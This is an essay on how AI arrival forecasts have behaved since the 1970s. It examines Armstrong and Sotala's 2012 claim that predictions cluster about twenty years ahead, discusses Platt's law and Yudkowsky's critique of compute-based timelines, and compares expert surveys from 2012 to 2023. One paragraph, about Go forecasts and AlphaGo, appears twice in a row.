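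Predictions therefore varied more than the phrase "the same prediction every year" suggests. A few famous early researchers expected AI within a generation, but most of their colleagues in 1972 expected it much later. The public predictions of the 1990s and 2000s resembled each other.

### What a constant distance means

The third step of Armstrong's argument is that well-informed forecasters would not keep predicting AI about twenty years ahead. AI Impacts grants that if Armstrong was right that people had done this, it would be some evidence that they were failing to use information, because the passage of time, at least, is new information. But it adds that under some reasonable prior beliefs about when AI will arrive, the predicted wait stays the same as time passes.

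The simplest case is a constant chance. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it doesn't arrive is 0.966 for one year and 0.966²⁰ for twenty, which is almost exactly one half, so the median is twenty years away. If AI still hasn't arrived ten years later, the same calculation again puts the median twenty years away. This person would have predicted 1990 in 1970, 2010 in 1990 and 2030 in 2010, without being biased or ignoring anything they believed relevant.

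The record would not necessarily discredit these forecasters, either. A forecaster who gives a median date sees a 50% chance that it will pass without AI. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the chance of sixty years without it is about one in eight, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

Predicting that AI is always the same number of years away makes most sense if AI depends on an insight that could come in any year, since a year without it doesn't bring AI closer. If AI depends on grind, or steady work, each year's progress reduces what remains, and the predicted distance should shrink. A constant distance therefore counts more heavily against forecasters who relied on growing computer power. Their method implies a fairly fixed date, so if the date keeps moving, something in the method was wrong.

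A constant chance is also a special case, because under any other distribution the failure of AI to appear changes what one should expect next, as a commenter observed in *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise*. A forecaster who assumes a constant 3.4% chance each year has to be sure of that figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could be. Someone who is unsure should treat each year without AI as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked. Davidson (2021) set out a family of rules for doing this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. In a simple version that starts with a median wait of twenty years, the yearly chance begins at 4.8%. After thirty years without AI, the yearly chance is 2% and the median wait is fifty more years.

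By that standard, forecasters who stayed at twenty years for decades learned too slowly from the years that passed without AI. But they were also learning from other things, including faster computers and more capable programs. Such progress could reasonably shorten the distance again, roughly canceling the effect of the wait. One can't tell from a histogram of distances whether a forecaster weighed both or would have said "twenty years" regardless of the evidence. To find out, one would have to look at the reasons people gave for their dates.

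## How the finding was repeated and how later forecasts compare

### The first readers

In the comments on *AI timeline predictions*, one reader concluded that, if the analysis could be trusted, anyone's predictions about AI were "pure noise". A second reader partly agreed, but warned that people who stop trusting experts usually start trusting their own guesses. The first reader then suggested looking for other predictions about the next fifty years or so that people had repeated unchanged for decades, and checking how they had turned out. The only examples that came to mind were flying cars and religious forecasts of the end of the world.

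The critic objected that this method lets people choose the comparison that gives the answer they already expect. The rest of the thread somewhat supports this objection. Other readers proposed nuclear fusion, space colonies and videophones, though someone asked about Skype. Another reader pointed out that electricity and mass production had also once sounded too good to be true. The critic concluded that people should widen their confidence intervals in both directions.

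Forecasts err in both directions. A commenter in the same thread expected computers to master the board game Go by about 2030, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Someone who ignores timelines and makes no plans for human-level AI is also acting as if it were far away.

A commenter in the same thread expected computers to master the board game Go by about 2030, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Someone who ignores timelines and makes no plans for human-level AI is acting as if it were far away.

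### How weak evidence became a "strong bias"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Armstrong worked, called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. He described forecasters' incentives much as Armstrong had. He also argued that, self-interest aside, a technology that will reshape the world within fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype, so someone who sees no prototype has grounds for choosing a later date.

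That reason is more convincing than the incentives, which evidently don't lead everyone to forecast twenty years ahead. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 online discussion of the book, pointed out that bank economists also want attention and a defensible position. Yet their long-term forecasts usually cover five years, and the commenter had never seen an explicit one beyond ten.

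Bostrom also wrote that the expected date of human-level AI had receded by a year every year since the 1940s. He quoted the 2012 paper on a different point, that predictions are "as confident as they are diverse". He thought surveyed experts gave too little probability to late dates, including dates after 2100.

Muehlhauser treated the finding more cautiously in his 2015 review of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive generally say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate feels too soon without a clear path to the technology, and a longer one feels overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. This claim is weaker than a preference for twenty years and fits the data more easily. Muehlhauser proposed testing it on old forecasts of spaceflight, self-driving cars and quantum computers to see whether the habit is limited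 to AI.

He still thought expert opinion carried some information, because experts could have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away, and they hadn't. His own 70% confidence interval ran from about 10 to 120 years, close to what the critic on LessWrong had recommended.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose own predictions are in the database, repeated the finding without its qualifications in his 2014 Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He wrote that the 2012 paper showed "a strong bias" towards dates 15 to 25 years ahead, and no difference between experts and non-experts. He concluded that nobody knows and people just guess. In the same essay he predicted that AI with intentions of its own would most likely take centuries. The LessWrong critic had warned about people dismissing experts' dates and then supplying their own, as Brooks did here.

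In December 2026, a widely read online encyclopedia's article on AGI printed Brooks's sentence almost word for word, in quotation marks, as a finding by Armstrong and Sotala. The wording almost certainly came from Brooks, because the article has "[a]" where he wrote "that" and repeats his statement that both authors worked at MIRI, although Armstrong was at Oxford. Further down, the article describes the paper again in a way readers could easily mistake for a second study, giving the range as 16 to 26 years and mentioning the criticism of how the paper separated experts from non-experts.

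Armstrong and Sotala reported "evidence" in their introduction that people tend to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, but called that evidence weak in the body of the paper. The word "bias" is as much of a problem as "strong", because it implies that something other than honest judgement produced the dates. AI Impacts found weak evidence that people tend to predict AI around twenty years ahead, but little evidence that a bias was responsible.

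### Platt's law

The cluster at 15 to 25 years is easy to confuse with Platt's law, a quip credited to the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary debate with several forecasters. His main target was a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. The report's median date for such AI was 2050, thirty years after it came out.

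Predictions in the 2012 database varied widely, with many people saying twenty years and some saying a century. Only about eight of the 95 lay between 25 and 30 years ahead, far fewer than between 15 and 25. The median in AI Impacts' cleaned version was thirty years, but that was not the usual answer.

Even the forecasts in Yudkowsky's dialogue don't fit the quip especially well:

| Forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
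|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1988: human-level AI | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | within 30 years | up to 30 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: self-improving AI | 2020 | 21 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001: a $1,000 computer matching the brain | 2023 | 22 |
| Open Philanthropy report, 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

Three of the five fall in Armstrong's range. Kurzweil's date is for hardware rather than AI. Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, gave a more careful estimate later in the same speech. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that the "thirty years" was a deliberate joke about Platt's law, which Vinge cited.

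Readers disagreed over how much Yudkowsky's argument depended on Platt's law. One thought he was saying that the 2020 report had so many adjustable assumptions that it could have produced almost any date, and that unconscious bias had led it to thirty years. On this reading the law is evidence, and the argument would be weaker if people typically said ten years or sixty. Another reader replied that the law was a jibe and that the argument would be the same without it. The name Platt appears only six times in about 20,000 words, and Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponent object to the remark about adjustable assumptions.

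The second reading fits the text better, because Yudkowsky's central objection would apply equally to a forecast of 2035 or 2090. He argues that a machine will use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's requirements are a poor guide to the machine's. He compares the method to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and expecting AI once computers can draw 20 watts. He says Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, since supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had forecast two years early, in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

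The imaginary opponent also has a good reply to the quip, that the report's method would have given a date of around 2050 in earlier years too. If so, the date is fixed, and it was thirty years away in 2020 only by coincidence. Yudkowsky's character answers that people keep trying this and it has never worked, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't settle whether the date was fixed.

### What surveys have found since 2012

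Surveys largely avoid the self-selection that affects the 2012 database. AI Impacts (2015) thought this self-selection made public predictions earlier overall, by less than a decade. It noted that self-selection should also produce too many very late dates, because people with unusually early or unusually late views are more likely to publish them.

The table gives the date by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, according to the median respondent or the survey's combined forecast. The 2012–13 figures come from Bostrom, and the figures from 2018 onwards come from AI Impacts.

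| Survey | Who answered | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, combined | Four groups, including AGI conference participants | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2013, one of the four | Most-cited AI researchers | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 2074 | 56 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 | 38 |
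| 2023 | Researchers from six AI venues | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the first and last rows don't show that AI stayed about 25 years away for a decade. The 2012–13 question was about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2016, 2022 and 2023 questions were about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher standard.

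Comparisons also depend on who was surveyed. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, 72 of the 170 people in the combined 2012–13 sample came from a conference on AGI, a field that attracts people who expect it soon. Muehlhauser preferred the survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, who were a less self-selected group, though only 29 replied. AI Impacts lists their median as 2040, but Bostrom and Muehlhauser both give 2050. AI Impacts probably copied the wrong line, because the dates in its row are identical to those for all four groups combined. If the median was 2050, leading researchers in 2013 were already expecting a wait of nearly forty years.

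The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys are the most useful to compare because they asked essentially the same question. The predicted date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the predicted wait shrank by about a year per year, as it should if people have a date in mind. The wait then fell by another fourteen years in a single year. A change in sample may explain some of that fall, since the 2023 survey drew on six venues rather than two, and 1,714 of its 2,778 participants answered this question, compared with 461 the year before. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with Bostrom's description of a date that recedes by one year per year.

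A commenter on the announcement of Armstrong and Sotala's paper suggested that the cluster might reflect a growing consensus on a particular date. The commenter thought the only test was whether experts would still favour 2040 or so as the 2020s and 2030s arrived. So far, the experts surveyed have not stuck to that date or kept predicting AI the same number of years ahead. Their forecasts moved to around 2060 and then most of the way back towards 2040.

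However, small changes in wording can matter more than ten years of progress. In 2023, some respondents were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation entirely, and their combined forecast was 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for machines outperforming people at every task, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. The economist Robin Hanson got a still more distant answer when he asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human level in the past twenty years. Most said 10% or less. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* notes that this pace implies a wait of about two centuries.

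A 2017 survey in AI Impacts' list compared experts with non-experts, a comparison that the misread column had spoiled in 2012. The 200 AI experts gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2109, the 101 robotics experts by 2118, and the 548 non-experts by 2060. The experts' dates were about half a century later, whereas in the 2012 database outsiders had tended to give later dates than researchers. This may be because outsiders who publish predictions differ from those who answer surveys.

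Expected timelines appear to have shortened further since 2023. The research firm AIMultiple summarised recent surveys of AI researchers as pointing to around 2040, about fifteen years from the end of 2025. Some prominent individuals had already shortened their estimates further. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2024 he put it at 5 to 20 years, with low confidence. Such statements are volunteered, so they probably make opinion look more hopeful or alarmed than it is, but Hinton's change of mind would be unexpected from someone who always says twenty years.

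### How the 2012 predictions stand in 2026

The median predicted date in Armstrong's database is 2030, so at most half of the predictions have come due. The predictions made between 2001 and 2011 that put AI 15 to 25 years away have dates between 2016 and 2036. By the end of 2026, about the middle of that period, probably fewer than half of these dates have passed, because many of the predictions were made near the end of the decade.

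Whether the expired predictions failed now depends on what counts as human-level AI. In 2012 Armstrong could treat every prediction whose date had passed as a failure without much argument. But in December 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we built AGIs" and that this had affected society less than people expected. In 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the start of the "AGI era". Both men have an obvious interest in saying so, but they may still be right.

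They have a serious case under the 2012 paper's definition, which is a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance. Their case is much weaker under the definition Muehlhauser proposed in his review. He required a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US government, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. Many of those occupations involve physical work, and Robohub reported in November 2026 that a new report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, still listed AI that acts in the physical world as an open grand challenge.

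Muehlhauser had expected this kind of confusion. He wrote that by the time a machine reached human level at the last required occupation, it would probably be far better than people at many others. People using different definitions could therefore give arrival dates years apart even if they agreed about what the machines could do.

The database counts Turing's forecast of a 30% pass rate by about 2000 as a failure. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy reportedly convinced 33% of judges, though many researchers objected to how the organisers ran the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, so Turing's date for the test he described was about 25 years too early. He gave no date for human-level AI, so we can't say whether he was early about that too.

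Whether the predictions made from 2001 to 2011 were accurate could depend on how human-level AI is defined. If it arrived in 2026, someone who said "twenty years" in 2006 was exactly right, and the forecasters whom Armstrong suspected of repeating old mistakes did rather well as a group. If it arrives in 2047, as the 2023 survey suggested, all their predictions of 15 to 25 years will have been too early.

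Even if the forecasts proved accurate, that would not show that the forecasters had known when AI would arrive. If it arrived in 2026, someone who had said "twenty years" every year since 1950 would also have been right in 2006, after 56 wrong predictions, and every date they gave after 2006 would have been too late.
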